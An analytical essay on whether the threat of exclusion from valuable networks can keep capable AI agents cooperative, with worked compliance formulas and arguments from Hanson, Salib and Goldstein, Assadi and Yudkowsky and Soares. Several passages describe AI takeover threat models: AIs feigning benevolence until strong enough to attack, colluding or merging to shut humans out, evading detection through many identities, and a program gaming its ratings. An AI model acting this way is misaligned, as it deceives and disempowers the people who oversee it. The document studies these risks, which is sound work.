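# Can Conditional Membership in Valuable Networks Keep Capable AI Agents Cooperative?

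## When the threat of exclusion changes what a member does

Conditional membership gives members access to a network's benefits only while they follow its rules. Merchant guilds, fishing communities and card-payment schemes have all used it. A gatekeeper decides whom to admit and whom to exclude for breaking the rules. Exclusion means withdrawing some or all of the benefits, temporarily or permanently. If the benefits are large enough, members may follow the rules even without courts or police to enforce them. The arrangement is under the most strain when members are powerful, meaning that they could do well without the network or that their departure would greatly harm the others. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now buy goods and read websites on people's behalf. The most capable of them could become powerful members of the networks they use, which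 raises the question of whether the threat of exclusion can keep them cooperative.

A small version of the problem already exists on the web. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, keeps a list of bots and agents that it vouches for. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires listed bots to identify themselves honestly, obey each site's crawling instructions and keep their request rates reasonable, and Cloudflare removes any service that breaches these requirements. In August 2025 it removed Perplexity, an AI search company whose software reads web pages to answer users' questions. In a statement carried by Search Engine Journal, Cloudflare accused the company of "stealth crawling" from undeclared addresses under a false browser identity. Perplexity disputed the account. If Cloudflare was right, Perplexity had already found a way to read pages without following the rules,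 so removal from the list was a weaker penalty than the policy's drafters would have hoped.

Perplexity was the operator in this case. An operator is the person or organisation that runs an AI agent and can be held responsible for it. People who think about such networks disagree over whether exclusion should apply to the agent or its operator.

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents which are each well aligned can still produce unsafe results together when they draw on the same finite resource, such as computing power or a public database. This is an objection to skipping the network and simply building agents that behave well, as some would prefer. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) extends the point to lasting populations of agents, whose conduct depends on the institutions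 around them as well as on each model. Both works mostly set out a research programme rather than results, but economists have long worried about this problem, and exclusion is one of the oldest remedies for it.

### Four terms

A club good is a benefit that many members can enjoy at once and from which a provider can exclude others. A payment network is one example. Street lighting is not a club good, because nobody can stop passers-by from using it. A public web page becomes a club good only when someone restricts access to it, and Cloudflare sells tools that do roughly this.

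In a repeated game, the same parties face the same kind of choice many times, and each can respond to what the others did before. Exclusion is a threat only when the game repeats, because a trader who will never come back to the market loses nothing when the market bans him.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on the next period compared with the present one. With δ at 0.9, a benefit of 10 in the next period counts as 9 today, and the same benefit one period later counts as 8.1. A low δ can reflect impatience or a real chance that the relationship will end before the next period.

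Conditional membership depends on something like a multipolar setting, in which several AI systems or their owners hold significant power and none dominates. A single dominant system would have no peers whose refusal to deal could hurt it.

### The compliance condition

Whether a member obeys depends on δ and four other quantities. Let v be the value of membership per period, and o the outside option (what the member can obtain per period without the network). Let g be the one-time gain from a violation, and p the chance that the gatekeeper detects the violation and expels the member.

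Mastercard's product page *Agent Pay for Machines* gives the example of a coffee shop's agent that buys photographs, a domain name and web hosting. The agent pays with credentials that the network issues and stays within a spending limit that the shop has set. Here v is what the shop gains each month from an agent with working credentials, and o is what it would gain if the agent had to pay some other way. Taking a supplier's work without paying for it would be a violation, and g would be the money saved.

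A member who always obeys receives v in every period. A member who breaks a rule today receives v + g today. After that, with probability 1 − p nobody notices and the stream of v continues. With probability p the gatekeeper expels the member, who receives o in every later period instead. The expected cost of the violation is therefore p times the loss of (v − o) in each future period. Seen from today, that loss weighs δ(v − o) in the next period, δ²(v − o) in the one after, and so on without end. The sum δ + δ² + δ³ + … equals δ/(1 − δ), so the member obeys when

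g < p × δ/(1 − δ) × (v − o)

The right-hand side is the value of the threat of exclusion. If a member cannot do better by cheating once, it cannot do better by cheating repeatedly, because it faces the same odds each time it is still inside the network. Game theorists call this the one-shot deviation principle.

Suppose membership is worth v = 10 per period, the outside option is worth o = 4, the discount factor is δ = 0.9, and the probability of detection is p = 0.5. An excluded member loses 6 per period, so the expected loss from breaking the rules is p × δ/(1 − δ) × (v − o) = 0.5 × 9 × 6 = 27, and a gain of 20 is not worth taking. If the outside option rises to 8, perhaps because a rival network has opened, while the rules and the quality of detection stay the same, an excluded member loses only 2 per period. The expected loss falls to 9, and the same gain of 20 becomes worth taking.

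| Change from the starting values | Worth of the threat | Gain from violating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 20 | Obeys |
| o rises from 4 to 8 | 9 | 20 | Violates |
| p falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | 16.2 | 20 | Violates |
| δ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 12 | 20 | Violates |
| g rises from 20 to 30 | 27 | 30 | Violates |
| o rises to 5 and p falls to 0.4 | 18 | 20 | Violates |

On its own, either change in the last row would leave the threat above 20 (at 22.5 and 21.6), but together they bring it below 20. A gatekeeper who watches one quantity at a time could miss the point at which compliance stops being worthwhile for the member.

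Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives nearly the same inequality for AI laboratories. A matchmaker pairs laboratories that want to share computing power or data, charges a fee on each deal and spends the money on alignment research. Two laboratories that have met this way could dodge the fee next time by dealing directly, but the penalty is exclusion from all later matches. If each laboratory gains 10 from a deal before a shared fee of 2, with one deal per period and δ at 0.9, dodging the fee saves a laboratory 1 but forfeits future deals worth 81. Kapelko concludes that the condition holds with a substantial margin, and adds that when there are only a few laboratories, future deals among them are nearly certain, which keeps the effective discount factor high. However, the margin depends heavily on two of his assumptions. He expects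 open accounts to expose every evasion, so his inequality omits p, and he sets the excluded laboratory's outside option at zero. With p at 0.5 and an outside option worth 8 of the 9 that a laboratory nets from each deal, the expected loss from dodging the fee falls from 81 to 4.5.

### What has to hold for the threat to be real

The formula assumes that the other members will carry out the exclusion, but they may not want to. An expelled member with good products is still a good trading partner, and each of the others gains by quietly continuing to deal with it. If a third of its old business survives the expulsion, the threat in the worked example falls from 27 to 18 and no longer deters a gain of 20. Networks have responded with internal enforcement, meaning penalties on members who keep dealing with someone the network has excluded. Economic historians have modelled this problem for medieval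 merchant guilds.

The offender must also be unable to make a fresh start, returning under a new identity that leaves the old record behind, because that turns permanent exclusion into a short suspension. With the starting values, an offender who can return to full membership after five periods stands to lose only about 11, and deterring a gain of 20 takes an absence of 13 periods. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this weakness. Its agent builds a reputation that brings in business. At each point the agent can keep serving customers honestly, or it can cash in by taking a share of the money passing through its hands, abandoning its record and starting again from a worse position. Cashing in costs the agent the future income its old reputation would have earned, plus the direct expense of getting back into business. If both are small, reputation alone may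 not keep the agent honest.

Gatta and colleagues also examine a partial remedy, a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct. In the worked example with the outside option at 8, the threat was worth 9. Adding a deposit of a little over 22, which the agent would lose with probability 0.5, raises the threat above 20 again. But the deposit also makes honest business more expensive, because it ties up money that an honest agent could have used elsewhere. They warn that it may also affect how much effort the agent puts into its work.

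The offender must also be unable to rewrite the rule. Gatekeepers have wide discretion over the rules. In September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026), Cloudflare began to block AI agents by default on any page that carries an advertisement, while still letting search crawlers through. That decision made good standing less valuable to every shopping agent, however well it had behaved. Nothing suggests that a member of the network dictated it, but a member who could dictate such decisions would not need to break rules, since it could change them to allow its own conduct or expel its competitors. Control of the rules or the gatekeeper by the members they were meant to restrain is called capture.

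For the threat to work, good conduct also has to protect the member, which the short formula does not show. If the gatekeeper has a 5 per cent chance of expelling an innocent member in each period, membership is worth less because it is less likely to last, and good conduct no longer guarantees it. With the starting values, this reduces the threat from 27 to about 17.

Blanket bans are the extreme form of exclusion. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced in October 2026 that the bank would keep outside AI agents from logging in to customer accounts. Hong (2026) reported in *'You don't want rogue agents'* that the bank still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open-banking providers. The ban may well protect customers, but it gives agents no reason to behave well, because it excludes careful and reckless agents alike. Any disciplining effect has to come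 from the open-banking channel, where an agent has access to lose.

Exclusion can also be partial. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a "soft exclusion" in which an agent keeps running but may deal only with a limited set of partners and under closer scrutiny, with restrictions that grow after repeated violations. Penalties that start small and grow like this are called graduated sanctions. In terms of the formula, soft exclusion leaves the offender with more than o, so it is a weaker threat than full expulsion. But a mistaken penalty also does less damage, so the gatekeeper can act on weaker evidence.

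### What greater capability changes

Greater capability can shift three of the quantities against cooperation. It can raise g, because a more able agent can take more at once. Hong cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, on an alleged crime spree by a team of three open-source AI agents. According to the note, the agents broke into at least 27 organisations, and two of the victims together lost over 600,000 card records. Trust adds to the temptation. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, a better reputation brings an agent more business, and so more money it could take by cheating.

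Capability can also raise o. An agent that can learn a new payment system in minutes loses little when it is shut out of the old one, and new ones are arriving. Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, lists rival networks or standards from Coinbase, Stripe and Google, but notes that agents still account for a small fraction of payments. The difference between v and o can be very small. *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that when JPMorgan blocked agents that shop with its customers' card numbers, agents were already paying with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Stripe also offered a one-time virtual card as a workaround, though merchants say it costs them more to accept. An agent whose customer holds a second card therefore loses almost nothing when JPMorgan blocks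 it.

Capability can also lower p. Gatta and colleagues point out that software can automatically create and coordinate many identities, which its controller can use to replace a disgraced agent or inflate ratings. Cloudflare describes a related difficulty it calls "transitive trust", in which a website may trust the company that runs an agent service but have no reason to trust each person who directs it. Cloudflare is experimenting with ways to pass on information about the end user, so that a site can respond to whoever is ultimately responsible.

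The discount factor also poses a problem when agents are short-lived. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for companies, expects payment agents to work in groups, on many sub-tasks and with limited lifespans. A lifetime ban would not deter an agent that exists for one afternoon, because it has almost no future to lose, but it could still deter the agent's operator, who will be around for longer.

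Failure isn't inevitable, because capability can also raise v. An agent that does twice as much business through a network has twice as much to lose there. If v, o and g all double in the worked example, the threat is worth 54 against a gain of 40, and the member still obeys. The condition becomes harder to meet when the gain from violation or the value of being outside the network grows faster than the value of being inside it, or when detection falls behind. Whether this will happen is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks.

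### Three positions and four questions

People disagree about what this means for advanced AI in a multipolar setting. Some argue that networks can be made so valuable, and exclusion so reliable, that even very capable agents will have an interest in keeping the rules. Others expect that such agents will sooner or later do better alone or with each other, and will then leave the network or shut weaker members (people included) out of it. A third group has given up on disciplining the agents directly and would instead threaten their operators, through registration that ties every agent to a person or organisation with something to lose.

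Four questions divide them.

- Do the others enforce? An exclusion that members ignore leaves the offender with most of v.
- Does the member still need them? This is the size of v − o, and it can shrink without anyone breaking a rule.
- Can violations be traced? Both p and the cost of a fresh start depend on linking an act to an agent, and the agent to someone who will still be around to bear the penalty.
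- Who controls the rules? A member who has captured the gatekeeper faces no threat at all.

Optimists about membership are right only if all four questions have favourable answers. Their opponents, for whom one unfavourable answer is enough, put most weight on need and control. Advocates of registration rely most on tracing. They can accept that an agent has no lasting identity or future of its own, as long as its operator has both, but they still require someone to enforce the penalty and a registrar that the largest operators do not control.

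## The case that membership can hold capable agents

People who think membership can hold capable agents tend to distrust the main alternative, which is to give AIs the right values before they become powerful. Their reason goes back at least to Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), written just after a workshop where most of two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson asked readers to suppose they had to leave their country and pick another. Few would choose by looking at a survey of the inhabitants' values. They would want a place where they could sell their skills, goods were cheap, and the law limited theft and violence.

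Hanson applied the same test to robots, in two stages. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be as able as possible, provided they obey the law, because able robots make better trading partners. Later, humans will be more like retirees abroad, with little to sell and living on what they own, so their safety will depend on robots respecting property. Hanson thought this respect could last if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, because a robot that wanted to strip humans of their property would then have to tamper with rules that protect its own.

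One reader objected that such a law would also have to prevent any single power from dominating, and later versions of the argument have had to deal with this. A reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that an AI that truly wanted people to get what they want would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. That is surely true, but Hanson's advice matters most if nobody can build such an AI, or if nobody can tell whether they have.

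### Attack or trade

Hanson offered an analogy but no model. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, models a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". The AIs have goals that their owners do not share. Current law treats the AIs as property, so an owner who notices the mismatch may delete or retrain them, and the police and courts will enforce the owner's right to do so. The AIs can foresee this. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. The table lists the humans' payoff first.

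| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AIs. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have gotten 3,000 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It depends only on the order of the payoffs, which reflects four assumptions: the winner gets to use what the loser would have used, fighting destroys wealth, attacking is better than being attacked, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most.

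Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help, because they already expect to be deleted. In the compliance condition, v is no higher than o, so they lose nothing by being excluded, and no rule can bind them until they have something to lose.

In the model, a right not to be deleted can keep AIs obedient, but the result is fragile. If the law makes humans leave the AIs 1,500 and keep 3,500, the AIs do better by obeying than by fighting, which would get them 1,000. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Anything the AIs gain from the right also comes out of the humans' share, so the AIs have reason to doubt that humans will honour it for long.

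Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without an enforceable contract, this deal is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both perform, but a side that cheats by taking the other's contribution without giving its own gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. A court that awards damages removes the temptation, because cheating then yields 2. Courts could enforce this kind of deal, but not a treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because whichever side won a conflict would control the courts.

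An attack worth 5,000 gains more than a single sale worth 3, but it ends trade between the two parties. If they keep trading instead, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 sales, more than it could have seized.

This count leaves out the discount factor. More rounds can make up for discounting only if it is very slight, though Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would in general just require more rounds. If δ is 0.9 per sale, an endless series of 3s is worth only 30 today, and δ would have to exceed 0.9994 for the series to be worth more than 5,000. The argument can still work if sales are frequent. If δ is 0.9 per year, 167 sales a year are enough, and Salib and Goldstein envisage billions of contracts.

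The trading future also has to be worth much more than the prize, because neither side can be sure that the other will trade. Even with the new rights, a side that expects an attack should strike first, so mutual attack and mutual trade are both possible outcomes, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. If the trading future is worth 5,001, a side should choose trade only when it is about 99.9 per cent sure that the other will do the same. If it is worth 10,000, any chance better than one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while humans could still dominate the AIs, as a costly signal that humans mean to trade.

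### What the result depends on

The model covers AIs of what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power. Humans can simply control weaker AIs. Much stronger ones could win a war while losing little, so rights would give them no reason to hold back. A war with AIs of moderate power would destroy enough that both sides could gain by settling. Suppose that war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each then expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both do better under any settlement that gives each of them more than that. But if the AIs had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they would expect 72 per cent from war and humans 8 per cent, so humans might have to accept a peace that leaves them with little more than 8 per cent.

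The argument relies most heavily on the assumption that AIs will want to buy human labour. Trade in resources alone ends once the resources have moved to whoever values them most. For trade to continue after that, humans need work to sell. Salib and Goldstein think an AI short of computer chips might keep buying human labour long after it surpasses people at every task. They concede that if human work loses its value, the AIs' best strategy is again to seize what humans have.

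Some evidence suggests that trade restrains violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities, which found less religious conflict today in places where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies concern people, and the difference in ability between humans and advanced AIs may be far larger than the differences among people.

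The game has only two players, so there are no other members to exclude an offender, but courts can do so once an AI owns property and relies on contracts. They can fine it or bar it from some kinds of business, much as a crooked lawyer loses the licence to practise. Salib and Goldstein would make AIs' property and contract rights conditional. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and stop recognising the contracts and property of those that did. Penalties would depend on how far a violation had moved the AI towards becoming ungovernable, even if it had done no harm yet. This is conditional membership administered by human courts, and it works only as long as they can enforce a judgment against a very rich AI.

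### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026) arrives at a similar proposal without assuming that AIs will want human labour. Assadi asks why the rest of the United States does not expropriate Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. Concern for Alaskans may be part of the reason, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that taking everything from one state would destroy trust in property everywhere.

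He treats secure property as a focal point, a rule that people follow because each expects the others to follow it. An AI that helps to expropriate humans weakens the expectation that protects its own assets. It also damages the economy in which it would spend its gains, because others stop working and investing when they fear the same treatment. The argument doesn't require humans to be useful, because robbing them would set a precedent even if they lived entirely off what they own.

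The argument then depends on how much the precedent of seizing the humans' property raises an AI's risk of losing its own. Suppose an AI's assets bring it 10 per period and δ is 0.9, so the assets are worth 100 today. Its share of the humans' property would bring a one-time gain of 20. If joining the seizure adds a 5 per cent chance, in each later period, that the AI loses all its own assets, their value falls to about 69. That loss exceeds the gain of 20, so the AI should refuse. If the added risk is 2 per cent, the value falls only to about 85, and the AI should join. The break-even risk is a little under 3 per cent per period.

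Assadi does not estimate this risk, and his historical examples are only a loose guide to it. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. Economic activity collapsed, and Lenin retreated within a few years. But the Bolsheviks attacked property in general, whereas AIs might rob only humans and, as critics argue, go on respecting each other's property. A closer parallel is the United States' removal of the Cherokees under Andrew Jackson, in breach of earlier treaties. By Assadi's account, this made other tribes less willing to take American offers seriously and worsened the wars that followed. The breach therefore harmed the United States, but it did so through the distrust felt by other potential victims, whereas Assadi's argument holds only if distrust spreads among the robbers.

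Giving AIs property rights would also change the kind of AI that companies want to build. If AIs could keep their wages, a developer would recover its costs only by training an AI that wanted to repay them. Assadi counts this as a commercial incentive to solve alignment, whereas Salib and Goldstein take the AIs' goals as given. But developers would also have a good reason to oppose these rights, because they might not be repaid.

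### Rules that could take its place

The argument fails if AIs would gain by switching to a different rule about whose property is safe. Assadi examines three such rules and thinks each is unlikely to prevail.

Under one of them, only a single dominant AI has secure property. An AI that could defeat everyone else on its own would have no peers left to draw lessons from what it did. Whether one could get so far ahead depends largely on whether AIs improving their own software would set off a runaway "software intelligence explosion". Assadi relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Estimates of r in other fields range from less than 1 for soybean yields to between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors. Assadi thinks it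 about 50 per cent likely that r for AI has been above 1 in recent years. He nevertheless gives an explosion only a 5–10 per cent chance, because it would have to run on a fixed stock of chips and AI-generated data, whereas recent progress came with growing supplies of chips and data.

That reduction is a personal judgement, and it should be smaller if better algorithms account for more of the recent progress than Assadi supposes. The 5–10 per cent estimate also doesn't cover every way the scheme could fail, since one AI could come to dominate slowly, and the other rival rules don't require an explosion. But the estimate matters a great deal to his argument, because AIs need time to acquire property and contracts inside human institutions before they could do without those institutions. He expects them to have that time, partly because their skills are so uneven. When he wrote, models that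 could solve olympiad problems still struggled with online shopping. Later in 2026, agents were already shopping with customers' cards, and JPMorgan was blocking them, so the unevenness may provide less time than he hoped.

AIs might instead respect only the property of those who coordinate as well as they do. Perfectly coordinated AIs would not need property rights among themselves and would lose nothing by destroying them. Assadi doubts that rationality alone would let AIs coordinate perfectly. Rational parties still fail to agree when each has private information it cannot safely reveal, or when they cannot bind their future selves. He thinks sharing source code would help only a little, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. The parties could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it, and a less sophisticated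 party might not know how to inspect it.

AIs could also be dangerous if they coordinated much better than humans, even if imperfectly. Assadi answers that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although its legal and organisational resources are far superior to his. But the man also has a state to protect him, which weakens the example. The record is worse where groups met without a shared legal system, and Assadi accepts that the colonisation of Tasmania was probably a total expropriation that benefited the colonisers. He concludes that the danger is greatest when a separate and very powerful society of AIs meets humans suddenly, and much smaller when many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that include people.

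AIs might also side with each other simply because they are AIs. Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world into groups never lead to war, and he sees no reason to expect AIs to unite rather than join mixed coalitions with humans. He makes an exception for the case where people keep AIs as slaves, because humans and AIs would then be the obvious opposing sides. Slave revolts have led to massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. Giving AIs rights would make the division between humans and AIs less sharp.

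### Order from voluntary exchange

The idea that software agents could own property is older than Hanson's essay. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed computer systems in which programs buy and sell storage, processing time and services, and sometimes hire people for problems that need human knowledge. Programmers had already learned to stop one piece of software from tampering with the contents of another, which Miller and Drexler regarded as a reinvention of property rights. They also thought computer systems had an advantage over human law because they can make theft impossible, while a legal system can only penalise it.

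Miller and Drexler (1988) argue in *Comparative Ecology* that where nobody can take goods by force, a program can get them from others only by offering something in return. Fraud remains possible, so wary buyers do better than trusting ones, and as wary buyers multiply, they drive out dishonest sellers. Even if a buyer never meets the same seller twice, a reputation agency can warn other buyers, which puts the seller in a repeated game with the whole community. The agents that survive are "productive and wary". This result is about idealised markets, which assume away much of the difficulty. Exclusion works in them because the system already prevents agents from seizing what others hold.

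Even without force, members can cheat the system that measures their worth. In EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of evolving rules of thumb, some rules rated others, and high ratings earned a rule more computing time. One rule reached the maximum rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever rules the program rated highly. Miller and Drexler suggested replacing ratings with a currency that no rule could create for itself. A group of rules that rewarded each other would then run out of money unless outsiders paid for its services.

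Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, extends the proposal to advanced AI. Each participant that is small compared with the rest relies on the others' work to reach its goals, so it has an interest in keeping dealings voluntary. One way to enforce this is to refuse to hire anyone who has broken a contract. But if one participant grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger, the shared expectation of voluntary dealing can collapse. Even a false belief that someone is about to take over could provoke a first strike. Unlike Assadi, Foresight Institute expects that some AIs could inspect each other's code and prove how they will behave, and it warns that they might use this ability to cooperate more effectively than humans. If that is right, a rule that protects only the best coordinators is more plausible than Assadi allows.

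### What would count against the view

The view predicts that capable agents will keep the rules as long as none can easily prevail alone and each has assets or future trade at stake. Agents with more to lose should therefore break fewer rules than equally capable agents with nothing to lose. Assadi's version also predicts that when a strong member robs a weak one, other strong members will cut ties with the offender or move their own assets out of its reach, even if they had no dealings with the victim.

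For practical purposes, the view would be wrong if one AI outgrew all its rivals within months, or if AIs from competing companies reliably acted together against people. Salib and Goldstein's model would be less credible if powerful members attacked partners whose trade was still worth more to them than what they could seize. Assadi's would be less credible if strong members plundered weak ones for generations while trading securely with each other. The two versions disagree about a weak member that has nothing left to sell but still owns a lot of property. Assadi expects that property to remain safe, whereas Salib and Goldstein expect the strong to take it.

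## The case that capable agents will leave or exclude others

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the strong to take the property of the weak, and they doubt that fear of setting a precedent will stop them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI that is smarter than people. They reply to proposals like Assadi's in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first question whether there will be many AIs with separate interests. One AI might make a breakthrough and dominate the rest before they catch up. Several might jointly build a successor that pursues a combination of their goals, or fuse their minds to avoid the losses from competing. They don't claim that any of this must happen, but a plan that keeps humans safe only while AIs remain rivals fails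 in each of these cases.

They also count any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as one AI, so a million copies of a model working towards the same end would be a single party. By that standard, a network with millions of agents might have only two or three members with independent reasons to enforce an exclusion.

### Hens and mice

If AIs do stay separate, they will want rules for dealing with each other. Two AIs could agree not to take or use each other's property except by trade. If humans could not resist much, that agreement would not need to recognize human ownership of most of the Earth.

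Assadi answers that an AI that robs humans would frighten other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, compare such an AI to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. His neighbours don't decide he is a thief and stop doing business with him, because his treatment of hens is no evidence of how he will treat other people. If AIs see humans the way the neighbours see hens, an AI can rob people without damaging its reputation among other AIs, and they won't exclude it.

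Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the final say on big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with the options written on it. Nobody could foresee the date of the revolution or the form of the next government, but humans would surely end up with almost all the power. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show that a prediction can be sound even when nobody can describe the steps leading to it. On this view, human property is not safe just because nobody has explained how AIs would get around the law.

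The mice are a weaker comparison than the hen. They do not know that they own anything, they cannot hire a lawyer, and the law requires them to govern as well as own. Assadi asks only that people keep what they have. He also expects AIs to earn most of the world's property, which would leave them less to gain by seizing the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a small remainder would be safe. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not give up even a few resources to keep its word to people.

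In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for his podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) argued that people who expect AIs to overtake them have the motive Assadi attributes to AIs, since they could set a good example by sparing weaker creatures. Yet as far as Filan knows, most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi replied that most humans have never thought about the matter, and that animals do not keep any rule against killing. The first reply does not cover people who think about AI for a living. The second is better because humans, unlike pigs, can keep a bargain.

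### A club that humans cannot join

People judge a business partner mainly by past conduct. AIs might be able to examine each other's minds and learn what a partner intends. If so, they could cooperate without any threat of exclusion.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mathematical version of this. MIRI researchers wrote programs that played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with no later round in which to punish a cheat, but with access to each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that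 both programs cooperate. A proof of it would make both cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and both programs can find it. This works even for FairBots with different source code in different programming languages. A related program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with opponents that provably cooperate with it, but cheats some of those that would cooperate even if it cheated.

Yudkowsky and Soares use proofs to stand in for more general reasoning and do not expect real AIs to run on them. Their concern is who could take part. They compare humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so the purchase makes sense only if the car has at least an 80 per cent chance of working. Some sellers can tell who understands cars. They are honest with mechanics and sell the broken cars to everyone else, so their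 reputation among mechanics does not help ordinary buyers. An AI could likewise deal honestly with AIs that can check its intentions and cheat humans, who cannot.

AIs might also be able to cooperate without needing to trust each other. Two of them could agree on a compromise between their goals, build a third AI to pursue it, and hand over their resources in small instalments so that neither risks much at once. Humans could not join on equal terms, because they lack the skill to propose a trustworthy design for the third AI or to recognise one that would cheat them.

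For example, suppose country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, the war would cost each side $1 trillion, and both know it. Both would gain by letting a ten-sided die decide, with A winning on nine of the sides. But if A lost the roll it could attack anyway, which would raise B's overall chance of being conquered to 0.99, so B should refuse to roll. A jointly built AI that controlled both armies could enforce the result and save the two countries $2 trillion. AIs that could enforce deals this way might not need the shared law that Hanson hoped would protect humans.

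Even if humans had a share in the joint AI, that share might not last. When two parties hold different beliefs, each will accept bets on its own forecasts, and an arrangement that captures every mutual gain in effect makes those bets for them. The joint AI therefore gives more weight over time to the wishes of whichever party predicts better. If both start with equal weight, and the AI party assigns a probability of 0.9 to each event that occurs while the humans assign 0.6, the humans' weight falls to about 12 per cent after five such events.

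Merging could also exclude AIs that people control. An AI whose owners can switch it off or retrain it cannot assure a partner that it will keep to the terms of a merger, so AIs without such owners may refuse to merge with it. If merging brings a large competitive advantage, companies will have a reason to give up control of their agents.

### Good conduct while weak

People might hope to learn which agents are safe by trading with them for years. This works only if a dangerous agent would have behaved differently in that time. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that whether an AI turns aggressive depends on how much it expects from cooperating, compared with what it expects from an attack that may succeed or fail. If q is the chance of success, W the value of winning, L the value of losing and C the value of cooperating, the AI attacks when

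q × W + (1 − q) × L > C

If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and cooperating 30, the AI cooperates as long as its chance of success is below 30 per cent. Once it is strong enough to have a 40 per cent chance, it attacks, even though its goals have not changed. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, add that such an AI may pretend to be benevolent until it is powerful, because it can achieve nothing if humans destroy it first.

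An observer may think it equally likely that an AI cares about people and that it is cooperating only until it is strong enough to stop. If both kinds of AI always behave well while they are weak, even a thousand honest deals leave the odds unchanged. If the second kind gives itself away in 1 per cent of deals, a hundred clean deals raise the probability that the AI cares about people from 50 to about 73 per cent. More capable agents presumably give themselves away less often, so a clean record is least informative about the agents that people most need to understand.

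This does not refute the case for conditional membership, which requires only that agents obey while obeying benefits them. The danger is that networks may respond to years of good conduct by giving an agent lighter checks and control of more money, which would raise q.

Shulman suggested making cooperation more attractive. Suppose the AI values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If humans can credibly promise it enough to make cooperating worth 60, it will hold back until its chance of success passes 60 per cent. An AI with easily satisfied wants might get 95 by cooperating, and would then attack only if it was almost sure to win. But an AI that is certain of winning will still attack if it values victory more than cooperation.

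Good conduct may not become a habit before an AI is capable enough to leave or exclude others. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, thought that a very intelligent AI could not be relied on to keep a benevolent disposition or come to value human welfare for its own sake unless people designed it to. An AI that wants something else has a reason to resist acquiring new goals, because it would then stop pursuing its present ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a young AI can make promises for the much more capable one it may become, just as few adults feel bound by what they promised at the age of four.

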